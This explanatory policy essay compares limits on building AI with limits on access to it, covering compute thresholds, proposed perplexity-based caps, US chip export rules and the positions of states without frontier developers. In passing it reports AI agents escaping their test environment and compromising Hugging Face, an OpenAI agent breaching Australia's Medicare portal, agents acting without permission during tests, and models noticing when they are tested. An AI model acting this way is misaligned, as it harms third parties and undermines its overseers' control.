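# Limits on building AI, limits on access to it, and the interests of states without frontier developers

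## Limits on building, limits on access and who sets them

AI red lines are limits that nobody is supposed to cross when making or using artificial intelligence. A few are in law, companies have promised others, and many are still proposals. One red line might stop a company from training a system above some level of ability. Another might allow the training but stop the company from selling the finished system, or the chips needed for such training, to a buyer abroad. People who debate AI governance tend to call either rule "strict". For a government with no such company in its country, though, the training rule restricts companies elsewhere, while the sales rule restricts what its own ministries, universities and businesses can buy.

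Nearly every government is in that position, because nearly all the companies that train the most capable systems are in the United States and China. One might expect these governments to favour tighter limits on what the companies may build and looser limits on who may have access to the results, though they may not. A government with those preferences may not want rules that are stricter, or looser, overall, which makes its position hard to describe in terms of *stringency*, meaning how strict a set of limits is.

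### Building, access and use

A *frontier model* is a model at or near the highest general capability reached so far, and a *frontier developer* is a company or laboratory that trains such models. Training produces *weights*, the learned numbers that make up the model. Whoever holds the weights can run the model and alter it, for instance by removing its safeguards. Some developers publish their weights, and anyone can download these *open-weight models*. Others keep the weights on their own servers and sell *hosted access*, which lets customers use the model over the internet.

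A *limit on building* is a rule on what a developer may train, improve or run internally. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, adopted one for itself. It will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones, and the delay could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). The rule does not directly affect customers. Running a finished model in-house counts as building because it is part of how a company makes the next one. Models now write most of the code at the major AI companies, as Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, notes in *Policy on the AI Exponential*.

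A *limit on access* is a rule on who may obtain or use models, weights or chips. For example, the United States requires a licence to ship the most powerful AI chips to China, whether the buyer wants them for hospital scheduling or for training a chatbot.

A *limit on use* is a rule on what anyone may do with an AI system, whoever built it. The European Union's AI Act prohibits social scoring, which means rating people on their behaviour and then treating them worse in unrelated parts of life. A town council in Portugal that does this breaks the law whether it bought its software from a small local firm or from Google.

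Rules can be classified by whether they restrict training or running a model in-house, supplying something to others, or using a system one already has. Some laws fit more than one category. The AI Act's ban on social scoring covers selling a system for that purpose as well as using one, so it is partly a rule for suppliers. But the ban depends on the system's purpose, and a company may build and sell an equally powerful system for something else.

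Many of the best-known red lines are limits on use. Maria Ressa, the Filipino journalist and Nobel laureate, announced the Global Call for AI Red Lines at the United Nations in September 2025, with more than 200 prominent signatories. It asked governments to agree on international red lines by the end of 2026. The organisers did not settle on a final list, but they offered eight examples. Four concern what people do with AI: giving it authority over nuclear weapons, letting weapons kill without meaningful human control, using it for mass surveillance and social scoring, and letting it pass itself off as human. Two would restrict building by banning the development of systems that can copy or greatly improve themselves without human authorisation, and of systems that people could not shut down after losing control of them. The remaining two would restrict the release and deployment of cyberattack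 agents and of systems that help to make weapons of mass destruction, so they are closer to limits on access.

A government's support for a ban on autonomous weapons is poor evidence that it wants OpenAI to train smaller models, although speeches at the United Nations often use "red lines" for both kinds of limit. A government that supports a limit on mass surveillance accepts a restraint on itself, because the limit applies to the police in Nairobi as well as in Los Angeles. A limit on building AI, however, restricts perhaps a dozen companies, mostly in two countries.

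### States that build no frontier models

A *non-developing state* is a state with no frontier developer on its territory. Many of these states are also developing countries, but that term refers to income and economic structure. Switzerland, which is rich, and Kenya, which is a developing country, are both non-developing states. China calls itself a developing country and is home to several of the strongest developers in the world. It also works closely with the Group of 77 (G77), a United Nations bloc of more than 130 developing countries that usually speaks as "the Group of 77 and China". A G77 statement on AI can therefore be made in the name of China, which trains frontier models, while Switzerland and Norway, which train none, have no part in it.

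A few states are hard to classify as having or lacking a frontier developer. Google DeepMind has its head office in London but belongs to an American company. France has Mistral, which trains capable models some way behind the best, and the United Arab Emirates has funded its own large models. Whether such states count depends on how close to the frontier a developer must be. Most states have no developer near it.

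### How limits on building work

Legislators have mostly reached for *training compute*, the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. Engineers count these in FLOP, short for floating-point operations, and a rule of thumb gives the total:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. For each token, training takes about two operations per weight to process the text and about four more to calculate how to adjust the weight. Training a model with one trillion weights on 17 trillion tokens therefore needs about 10^26 FLOP. For models that use only some of their weights for each token, N is the number used.

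Compute thresholds appeal to regulators because a developer knows N and D before training starts, so the law can apply before the model exists. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" once its training passes 10^25 FLOP, and the developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model and reduce the risks it finds. California's SB 53, enacted in 2025, sets its threshold at 10^26 FLOP and requires the largest developers above it to publish a safety framework. Neither law limits how much compute a developer may use. The effect of a threshold depends on what the law requires when a developer reaches it, which may be filing paperwork, waiting for permission or stopping altogether. Some treaty proposals do make a compute figure a ceiling, and they combine it with controls on chips.

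The European states that wrote the 10^25 threshold have, Mistral aside, almost no company near the frontier, and the developers with the most duties under it are American. So states without frontier developers can write rules for those developers if they have a market the developers want. Reliance on the market also limits the rule, because the duties attach to models that a company places on the European market. A developer that trains a model and uses it only inside its own offices in California has far fewer duties under it.

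Compute also measures the effort that goes into training a model, though the concern is what the model can do. As methods improve, developers can get the same ability from fewer operations, so a skilled developer may train a strong model that falls below a fixed compute threshold.

A capability threshold avoids that problem by testing what the model can do. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), an outline for American legislation, sets out five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and "pacing the frontier". Strictly, only the speed limit and pacing are limits on building; the other three let outsiders see what the companies are doing. By pacing, Amodei means "blocking the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds" when safety and security have not kept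 up (quoted in Ortutay, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, 2026). The difficulty is then testing rather than arithmetic, because somebody has to decide which abilities count, design tests for them, and run the tests early enough for a halt to be useful.

Companies have already paused work voluntarily. *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Axios, 2026) reports that OpenAI stopped parts of its frontier work after its agents escaped their intended environment and compromised Hugging Face, a site where researchers share models. Anthropic delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027. *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the main reasons given by Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, were to improve the model's alignment,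 meaning how well its behaviour fits human intentions, and to guard its weights better. Guarding the weights limits access, so Anthropic is delaying building a model partly to better control who can get it.

These pauses show little more than that a halt is possible in practice, since each company chose when to pause and can choose when to resume. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts the reasoning behind Anthropic's restraint, which is that a leading company with good practices pulls its rivals up to its own standard. He considers that standard "woefully inadequate" and thinks a race towards it would not make up for the accompanying race towards more capable AI.

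Licensing would move at least part of the decision from the company to a regulator. A developer would need the regulator's permission before training a model above some threshold, much as a utility needs permission to build a reactor. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested something similar to the US Senate in 2023. Amodei's 2026 outline instead applies licensing to testers, with the government either testing models itself or licensing outside organisations to do it. China already requires companies to register chatbots and similar services before offering them to the public, but this permission covers only release, so a company can train its model before registering.

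### The proposal for common limits

Until late 2026, nearly all such thresholds belonged to one company or one jurisdiction. On 30 November, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed something broader in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*: "limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human ability. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, sets out the proposal's two principles. The limits may loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and a developer should have to show that it has adequate safeguards before it passes each threshold. Altman and Brockman argue that the rules must apply to all laboratories because otherwise the careful ones fall behind, and they add that OpenAI's pause in September came "at a real competitive cost".

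A common limit needs a common yardstick. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested one the week before: perplexity, which OpenAI calls its "closest approximation of model IQ". Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. Give the model a passage of n tokens, and let p_i be the probability that it assigned to the token that in fact came at position i. Then

log-perplexity = −(1/n) × (ln p_1 + ln p_2 + … + ln p_n)

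and lower is better. A model that gave every correct token a probability of exactly one half would score ln 2, or about 0.69. Pachocki expects new and transformative abilities to appear between roughly 0.68 and 0.7, in the passage that Davidmanheim (2026) quotes in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*. If the logarithm is the natural one, this is the region where a model is on average about as unsure of the next token as of a coin toss. Pachocki does not claim to know what the abilities will be. In the same region Pachocki expects today's ways of auditing models to work less well, and models to notice more often that someone is testing them. Developers would commit themselves not to cross a limit until they had reached a stated milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. One example of a milestone is a successor to the monitors that now read a model's written reasoning for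 signs of trouble.

Davidmanheim objects that different companies' perplexity scores can't be compared. Anthropic's models cut text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Suppose two equally good models assign the same probability to a passage, with a total negative log-probability of 91. One cuts the passage into 130 tokens, so its log-perplexity is 0.70. The other cuts it into 182, and its lower score of 0.50 makes it appear far better. Dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens would remove this distortion if the companies also agreed on the test passages. Pachocki did speak of perplexity "and other measurements", so the objection applies to a naive version of the plan that uses perplexity alone.

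Anthropic replied on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), published the company's own scores, which laboratories rarely share, and offered to work on common measures. He also raised a more fundamental limitation than the trouble with tokens. Perplexity describes a model after pretraining, the first stage, in which it learns to predict text. It doesn't measure the effects of the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which the developer rewards the model for solving science problems, writing working code or being helpful. Kaplan considers perplexity useful for research, such as forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but says a complete scheme would have to compensate for its drawbacks as the basis for a limit. A limit based on perplexity alone would almost certainly lead developers to spend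 more of their money on reinforcement learning. California's compute threshold is cruder in other ways, but it does count the operations a developer uses for reinforcement learning.

Two of the leading developers now say publicly that they want to pace frontier development by shared measures, but they have not settled which measures to use. According to Constantin, the proposal of 30 November does not say where the first limit should lie, who would check that developers keep to it or what would happen if one did not. Altman and Brockman say that society must decide how far AI should exceed people. Because the plan names no checker and sets out no procedure, governments such as Indonesia's or Brazil's have no role in that decision yet. In September, however, Altman had taken an earlier call for shared standards to the UN Security Council, where states without frontier developers do have seats.

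A limit that only the leading developers observe also does not last long. OpenAI expects models from around the world, including open-weight ones, to come closer and closer to today's frontier. A rule for American laboratories would then bind a shrinking share of those who can build what it forbids. Amodei's plan has a related gap, which he tries to close by limiting access. He wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls". This pairs stricter limits on building with strict limits on access, which is close to the opposite of what one might expect states without frontier developers to want.

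### How limits on access work

Chips are the easiest thing to control, because they are physical objects and very few companies can make the best ones. The American company Nvidia designs most of them, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them. US export law also covers goods that foreign factories make with American technology, so it applies even to chips that never pass through the United States. A seller who wants to ship a controlled chip applies to the Bureau of Industry and Security, an agency of the Commerce Department, for a licence. The bureau follows a stated policy for each destination. Under a "presumption of denial", it refuses the licence unless the seller persuades it otherwise, while under "case-by-case review" it has no default decision.

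The bureau decides which chips to control using a measure called total processing performance, which is the chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024, performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a total of roughly 15,800, well above the 4,800 at which the main control begins.

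Weights are harder to control because they are a file. Under a control on weights, sending the file to a foreign server or buyer counts as an export that needs a licence. This works only while the owner keeps the file secret. US export rules do not cover published information, so an open-weight model is outside such a control from the day its developer posts it.

Companies also limit access when no law requires it. Most keep the weights of their best models private and sell only hosted access, so that they can refuse a customer, block a country or cut someone off. A developer may also withhold a strong model from the public and offer it only to customers it chooses.

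### The AI Diffusion Rule

The most ambitious limit on access so far came in the last days of Joe Biden's presidency. On 13 January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), a regulation covering chips and weights worldwide that soon became known as the AI Diffusion Rule. The bureau's stated aim was to "cultivate secure ecosystems" for the spread of AI and advanced chips.

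The US Commerce Department's AI diffusion rule required a licence for advanced chips everywhere, whereas earlier controls had named particular destinations. The law firm Kelley Drye explained in *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking* (2025) that the requirement applied whether a company shipped the chips from the United States, re-exported them or passed them on within a foreign country. Exceptions to the requirement sorted the world into three groups, which commentators called tiers.

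The top tier held 18 allies: Australia, Belgium, Britain, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Taiwan. Companies based there could keep buying chips for use there with few formalities. The list included no country from Africa, Latin America, South Asia or Southeast Asia. The bottom tier held China, Russia, Iran and other countries under US arms embargoes, including several African states, among them Sudan, Somalia and Zimbabwe. The bureau's default was to refuse applications to export chips to these countries.

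Everyone else, well over a hundred countries, went into the middle tier, where the bureau set a cap. Each country could receive chips with a combined processing performance of 790 million over the years 2025 to 2027. Divided by the 15,800 of a single H100, that comes to about 50,000 chips. The figure was the same for every country, so India would have had one chip for every 29,000 people or so and Luxembourg one for every 14. There were several ways around the cap:

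- A buyer could order up to about 1,700 H100s a year without touching the national total, which would have covered most universities and ordinary businesses.
- A government that signed an agreement with Washington on security and export controls could double its country's cap to about 100,000.
- A company from a middle-tier country that met the bureau's security standards could apply for trusted status and reach about 320,000 chips by the end of 2027.
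- The big cloud companies from the United States and the 18 allies could build data centres in the middle tier outside the caps, as long as they kept at least three quarters of their AI computing power in the top tier and put no more than 7 per cent in any one middle-tier country.

The last of these strongly influenced who would own AI computing in the middle tier. A country could host a great many chips if Microsoft or Google owned them, but far fewer if they had domestic owners.

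The bureau wrote a separate control for model weights. It covered closed models, whose weights had not been published, if they were trained with 10^26 FLOP or more. Companies based in the 18 allied countries had an exception, and the bureau reviewed other license applications with a presumption of denial. Open-weight models were exempt, as was any closed model trained with less compute than the strongest open one, so the threshold would have risen as open models grew. Selling hosted access did not count as exporting weights, so a bank in Lagos could have paid to use the best American models over the internet. It could also have downloaded any open model, but it could not have held a controlled model's weights on its own machines.

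The tiers did not follow wealth or whether a state builds frontier models. Switzerland, Israel, Singapore, Poland and Portugal shared the middle tier and its cap with Kenya and Bangladesh, while Belgium and New Zealand were exempt even though they build no frontier models. A limit on access can therefore divide states without frontier developers, which a limit on building mostly does not, and Belgium and Kenya probably viewed this one differently.

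### The withdrawal and what came after

No one ever had to comply with the caps. The rule took effect immediately, but companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, according to Faegre Drinker's *U.S. Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule Implementing Its Framework* (2025). The notice from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) delayed some of the security requirements by a full year. On 13 May the bureau, now under President Trump, announced that it was rescinding the rule. It told its officials not to enforce it and promised a formal notice and a replacement, according to an updated note on Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). One reason the bureau gave was the damage to relations with dozens of countries that the rule had put in a second tier. It is therefore unknown how middle-tier governments, which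 had four months' warning of the caps, would have behaved under them.

The older controls from 2022 and 2023 remained. These require licences for advanced chips to China, Russia and some forty other countries that Washington regards as risks for diversion or military use, including Vietnam and much of the Middle East. Kenya and Chile are not among them, so after the Diffusion Rule ended, buyers there again needed no special licence for an ordinary purchase of AI chips. The caps and the separate control on weights both went unenforced. The Trump administration turned to deals with particular governments, notably in the Gulf, instead of one schedule for the whole world.

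Policy towards China has moved both ways. In January 2026 the bureau replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips of about the class of Nvidia's H200, a stronger relative of the H100. In late 2026 pressure in Washington for tighter rules again focused mainly on China. Mowshowitz lists three bills that Amodei supports. The MATCH Act would press allied countries to match American controls on chipmaking equipment, the AI OVERWATCH Act would give Congress a say over sales of advanced chips to rival states, and the Chip Security Act would require exported chips to carry some means of confirming their location. None of them would bring back a cap for Kenya, but the location requirement would also apply to chips exported to countries that nobody in the debate regards as an adversary.

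### Who writes the limits and who pays for them

A chip control that limits access from the seller's point of view also limits what the buyer can build. The Diffusion Rule was a US export rule, but it would have capped what middle-tier countries such as Brazil and India could train. An H100 running at 40 per cent of its peak speed, a typical figure for large training runs, performs about 4 × 10^14 operations per second. A country that pooled its entire cap of 50,000 chips would have needed about 58 days to reach 10^26 FLOP, the amount of training computation at which the bureau's control on weights began. It could therefore have trained such a model, but only by setting aside all other uses of the chips for two months. A model requiring ten times as much computation would have taken more than a year and a half.

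A government that asks for free trade in chips is asking for both access to AI for its people and room to build its own. It can ask for both and still want a firm limit on what OpenAI may train. When such a government says that it favours "fewer restrictions", its position is unclear unless it specifies who would face fewer of them.

The table covers each instrument separately. The burden of a limit often falls on people other than those it binds. A chip licensing rule, for example, binds Nvidia, which loses a sale, but it also leaves the buyer without the computer.

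| Instrument | Kind of limit | Who writes it | Whom it binds | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on social scoring (EU AI Act) | Use | EU institutions and member states | Anyone who sells or uses such a system in the EU | Agencies and firms that wanted to use it |
| Training-compute threshold (EU, California) | Building, though so far it brings duties and no ban | Legislatures, including states with no frontier developer | Developers above the threshold who fall under that law | Developers; customers, if a release comes late |
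| Common capability limits (OpenAI's proposal) | Building | The developers themselves, as things stand | Developers that agree to them | Those developers; everyone who waits longer for the benefits of stronger models |
| 14-day wait before a new model helps to improve later ones | Building | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Licence to train (proposed) | Building | The government of the country where the developer works | Developers in that country | Developers, above all new ones |
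| Chip export licence | Access for the seller; building for the buyer | US Commerce Department | Chip sellers and anyone who resells their chips | Foreign buyers and their countries; chip sellers through lost sales |
| Control on weights (Diffusion Rule, never enforced) | Access | US Commerce Department | Owners of closed models | Foreign customers that want to run a model on their own machines |
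| Release to chosen customers | Access | The developer | The developer's own sales staff | Everyone the developer leaves out |

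## The case for stricter limits on building and freer access

When a company in California trains a more capable model, it keeps the profit after American taxes, and American voters can remove the politicians who let it take the risk. People in Ghana or Norway get little of the money and have no vote, but if the model escapes its developer's control or helps someone make a pathogen, the damage could easily reach them. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues point out in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) that states without a frontier developer have to govern models from abroad whose makers they cannot license or tax.

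A self-interested government without frontier developers has reason to want a firm limit on building, because it shares the danger of each new model and gets little of the reward. It also has reason to want easy access to existing models, because a limit on access harms it immediately. In June 2026 a US export-control directive required Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency*. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for all users until Washington lifted the controls. A hospital in Jakarta that relied on one of them would have lost it without any change in Indonesian law.

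Buyers may also gain more from access than sellers do. *How can the middle powers avoid getting trounced*, a plan for states that rank below the United States and China, depends partly on the hope that AI companies will not capture most of the economic value of AI. If they don't, the foreign buyer loses more than the company does when a government blocks a sale.

### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are imaginary. One state is home to a frontier developer and another is not. The developer is ready for a frontier step, meaning that it could train a model clearly stronger than any before it. The step would be worth 100 to the developer's state in profits, taxes and military strength. It would be worth 10 to the non-developing state, which would get some cheaper services and perhaps a new drug or two. There is also a 2% chance of a disaster that would cost each state 1,000,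 so each has an expected loss of 0.02 × 1,000 = 20. The net values are:

- Developer's state: 100 − 20 = +80
- Non-developing state: 10 − 20 = −10

Suppose that the developer also has an older model that it could sell abroad. Access to this model is worth 10 to the non-developing state. There is a 0.2% chance that somebody misuses it and causes a disaster of the same size, which gives each state an expected loss of 2. The developer's state would earn 3 from sales, but it would also lose 5 because its rivals would catch up a little. The net values of access are:

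- Non-developing state: 10 − 2 = +8
- Developer's state: 3 − 2 − 5 = −4

Adding the two decisions together gives four possible outcomes:

| Frontier step | Older model | Non-developing state | Developer's state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked | Sold abroad | +8 | −4 |
| Blocked | Kept at home | 0 | 0 |
| Goes ahead | Sold abroad | −2 | +76 |
| Goes ahead | Kept at home | −10 | +80 |

The two states rank these outcomes in exactly opposite orders. (Adding the values assumes that selling the older model does not help anyone to build the next one, which critics of the distinction between building and access would dispute.)

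The two states in the example disagree about building only when the chance of disaster is between 1% and 10%. The non-developing state breaks even at 1%, because a 1% chance of losing 1,000 offsets the 10 it stands to gain. The developer's state breaks even at 10%. Below 1% both states want the step, and above 10% neither does. Some estimates of the danger from superintelligence are higher than 10%. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, draw on surveys of AI researchers to put the chance that a race to superintelligence ends in catastrophe at 15%. At 15%, the developer's state would expect to lose 50 on balance, so it would also want to stop.

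The main result of Roussel and colleagues is similar. They use game theory to show that a moratorium on superintelligence serves each racing state's own interest once the harm from losing control is great enough. Their model includes only two states, which they justify by the concentration of computing power and talent, so it leaves out bystanders. Unlike the example, it includes a rival. A state that pauses alone may lose its lead and still suffer a disaster that its rival causes, so it may race even though it would prefer that both stopped. A non-developing state doesn't have this problem, because it has no lead to lose.

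In their model, the loser of a race may still benefit from the winner's technology, which may explain the non-developing state's 10. A variable from 0 to 1 measures the winner's advantage, and at 1 the winner takes everything. In the example, a non-developing state would then gain nothing from the frontier step and have a net value of −20.

Different numbers would reverse these results. If the frontier step were worth more than 20 to the non-developing state, that state would want it to go ahead despite the danger. A government might reasonably value it that highly if it expected the new model to lead to an effective malaria vaccine. If the chance of misuse were above 1%, the expected loss from access would exceed 10, and the state would be better off without the older model. The developer's state refuses to sell only because it would lose some of its lead. If that loss were below 1 instead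 of 5, it would gain by selling. A sale to Kenya probably reduces the United States' lead very little unless the chips or weights travel on to China, so some of the disagreement over access is about China.

The developer's state could also pay for consent. If it handed over 11 of its 80, both states would come out ahead. This becomes harder as the number of non-developing states grows. Compensating eight that each lose 10 would use up the whole 80, and with nine the world as a whole loses from the step (80 − 90 = −10). The developer's state still gains 80 if it goes ahead without paying anyone. Economists call this an externality, a loss that falls on people outside the decision, and it is the strongest reason to expect non-developing states to want a stricter limit on building than the developer's government would choose. There are well over a hundred such states, although most are much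 smaller than the United States and would have less to lose in absolute terms.

### The breach of an Australian government portal

No disaster on that scale has happened, but developers have already caused smaller harms in countries that had no control over their work. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent (a system that carries out tasks with little supervision) got into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, while doing health research, according to Health Tech World's *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (2026). Coker's *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (2026) reports that the agent accessed both public and non-public files.

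OpenAI took months to tell the Australian government about the Medicare breach, a delay that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called "way too long" (Kobie, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*, 2026). Albanese described the breach in a speech at the United Nations and complained directly to Sam Altman. Three other government systems may also have been affected (Hollingworth, *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*, 2026). Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes emails and texts that show delays and worries in Canberra. By November the government was planning tougher treatment of AI (Information Age, *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*).

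Australia had no say in how OpenAI ran its agent, and a limit on which Australians could buy OpenAI's products would not have protected the portal. This supports the view that a state without frontier developers has an interest in what developers do internally. The incident is weaker evidence that Australia wants a ceiling on training. Albanese called the direct effects minor, and much of his public criticism concerned the late disclosure. A duty to report incidents promptly would address that complaint without limiting what OpenAI could train.

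The breach was one of several similar incidents. In July 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute and two frontier developers published accounts of agents that had acted without permission against real systems and people during tests of their abilities. Schwab and colleagues note that the institute counted 19 such incidents in ten test runs. Developers run many of these tests before they release a model, a stage that export controls on customers do not cover.

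The AI Diffusion Rule would have exempted Australia from its chip caps. But the American directive on Anthropic's models, which came in the same month as the breach, applied to all foreign nationals, including Australians.

### Abungu and colleagues on bystander states

Abungu, Malonza and Adan (2023), in *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?*, argue that countries such as India, Singapore and Brazil have more influence over dangerous AI than most researchers assume. They identify four sources of influence. A country may host the supercomputers or data centres that train a model. Its workers may rate a model's answers, and developers use those ratings to improve the model's behaviour (reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF). Its programmers may fine-tune an open-weight model (train it further for some purpose) and make it more dangerous. Its diplomats help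 to write international rules.

The evidence for diplomatic influence comes from older negotiations. India led developing countries at the 2015 Paris climate conference. Under the final agreement, developed countries should take the lead with economy-wide emissions cuts, while developing countries are only encouraged to move towards them. In 2001 poorer countries, led by South Africa, won a World Trade Organization declaration that let governments license cheap copies of patented medicines without the patent holder's consent. Together, the two campaigns closely resemble the divided preference, with heavier duties for the countries that do most to cause the problem and freer access to technology for everyone else.

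Abungu and colleagues, however, cite these cases to show that a story about development can change a treaty once enough poor countries adopt it. They fear that such a story would harm AI safety, because governments that came to see highly capable AI as essential for growth might support "less strenuous international rules" and relax their own laws to attract developers. In the worked example, these governments would believe that the frontier step was worth more than 20 to them. Abungu and colleagues therefore call for research and advocacy to persuade policymakers in these countries that the danger is serious, rather than assuming that those policymakers already want a strict limit on building.

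Unlike the divided preference, the paper leans towards limiting access. It recognises that open-weight models can speed up progress and spread control more widely, but its proposals address their dangers. Developers who fine-tune the most advanced ones would have to assess the risks and report problems to a government agency. If the resulting model matched the leading models in ability, it would need built-in monitoring and a controlled release, and a developer that found severe risks would need approval before releasing it. India or Singapore would impose these limits on access at home.

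A fuller case that poorer countries bear the costs appears in *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI* (2024), published by the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank. Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues expect most of the gains to go to rich countries and China. Automation could remove the cheap-labour advantage that many poorer economies depend on, and companies that moved call centres and IT work abroad might bring the work home and automate it. The paper also warns of deadlier wars, more durable dictatorships, mass manipulation, the loss of local cultures, and of mass death if developers cannot make highly capable AI follow human values.

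The paper argues that poorer countries must try to influence highly capable AI while companies are still developing it, because a country that waits until a model is finished has few ways to protect itself. Users can get around a national block with a virtual private network, and the data centres that run the model may be in another country. Regulators in poorer countries are also short of money and expertise, and in 2024 the authors knew of none that had investigated the use of AI in its society.

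Abungu and colleagues recommend milder measures than this argument would support. They suggest expert study groups, national and regional policies on highly capable AI, and coalitions that press Western governments and the leading companies to consider the effects on poorer countries. They propose neither a ceiling on training nor freer access. Freer access would worsen some of the harms they describe. They expect armed groups to get AI weapons from foreign backers and smugglers, more cheaply as prices fall, and repressive governments to use AI for surveillance. A government that took these warnings seriously might put the chance of serious misuse above 1%, the point at which access stops being worthwhile in the example.

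### The proposals for middle powers

A more forceful plan comes from work on "middle powers", states that matter in world politics but cannot compete with the United States or China in AI. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* (Amadori et al., 2025) considers what happens to these states if AI begins to automate AI research, which would keep increasing the leader's advantage. Amadori and colleagues expect a race between superpowers to end in one of three ways: one side gains a decisive advantage over everyone else, people lose control of the AI, or a superpower that is falling behind starts a war to stop its rival.

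All three are bad for a middle power. Its remaining option is to ally with one superpower and hope that it wins, which Amadori and colleagues call the "Vassal's Wager". That superpower would have to build superintelligence first, keep control of it and avoid a major war. Even then, the middle power would have no defence if its ally later chose to ignore its sovereignty. On this account, the frontier step has negative value for a middle power even when nothing goes technically wrong, so the case for a limit on building is stronger than in the worked example.

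The same group's companion paper, *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* (2025), proposes a binding agreement that could begin without either superpower. The agreement would set red lines for AI research and a penalty for crossing each one. Penalties would start with tighter export controls and rise through targeted sanctions and broad embargoes to complete economic isolation. In extreme cases, members could treat dangerous research as an imminent attack and claim a right of self-defence. All members would act together so that a superpower could not concentrate its retaliation on one of them.

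The agreement would take effect once its members had at least 20% of the world's economic output and 20% of its population. The European Union and India together would roughly meet both conditions. Each new member is meant to make staying outside more expensive, until even the superpowers prefer to join.

Access is where this plan departs furthest from the divided preference. Members would control exports of AI hardware and software and restrict imports of AI services from non-members. As long as the United States stayed outside, a member government would cut its citizens off from at least some American models. In the worked example, a state that joined would give up the 8 it gains from access and could avoid the 10 it expects to lose from the frontier step. Joining is worthwhile only if the agreement has a better than 80% chance of stopping the step. If the risk of disaster is 5% instead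 of 2%, the state expects to lose 40 from the step, and a 20% chance of success is enough. Governments that think the risk is small would therefore be hard to recruit. These calculations leave out any retaliation from Washington.

Members would also need a way to check that everyone was following the rules. For this, the proposal cites *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), drafted by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit. MIRI's agreement comes closer to combining stricter limits on building with freer access. It would restrict the scale of training and some kinds of research "while preserving access to current, safe AI applications". An earlier draft treaty, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), similarly envisages an international organisation overseeing a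 halt to the largest training runs while the benefits of safe systems spread around the world.

Neither draft starts from the interests of states without frontier developers, and the United States and China would lead MIRI's coalition. Preserving access is also a smaller commitment than extending it, since a country that could not get enough chips before the agreement would be no better off immediately after it.

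### Wanting a limit without the power to enforce it

The main objection to preferring stricter limits on building and freer access is that states without frontier developers cannot enforce a limit on building. Schwab and colleagues describe the analyst Anton Leicht's version of this objection. He argues that the EU has repeatedly delayed parts of its AI Act, that enforcing the law against frontier developers is politically risky, and that international agreements cannot bind a US government that sees control over its own AI industry as a strategic necessity. Leicht concludes that these states should work on how people deploy AI at home, and that using domestic laws to constrain frontier developers has become counterproductive.

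A state can want something it cannot enforce, as small island states do when they want large countries to burn less coal. But being unable to enforce a limit on building also makes a state's preference for one matter less. If pressing for the limit annoys Washington, and Washington controls the supply of chips, a government may ask for chips and stay quiet about the limit. It would still prefer to have the limit, but nobody could tell this from its behaviour.

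National laws fit this account. Schwab and colleagues examined 20 jurisdictions without a frontier developer, counting the EU as one, and looked for provisions on risk assessment, testing, prohibited practices and incident reporting. Only 22% of the provisions they found were in binding law. Outside the EU, no jurisdiction legally required developers to evaluate their models. Prohibitions covered uses of a system nearly four times as often as its capabilities. These figures don't show which governments do not want to limit building and which want to but see no point in trying.

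Some states have markets that developers want, but whether this gives them power over building depends on what developers must change to comply. Schwab and colleagues discuss the argument that a company can train one model for the whole world and prepare the extra paperwork only for Europe. European data-protection law spread abroad because companies had to rebuild their systems to comply, and AI rules may not have that effect. The reply is that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice apply to the model itself. Making a different model for each market would be expensive, so companies that sign the code have reason to follow it everywhere. This reply seems right for measures that change training, and such measures give real influence to the EU and perhaps to India or Brazil. Kenya's market is too small to give it the same influence.

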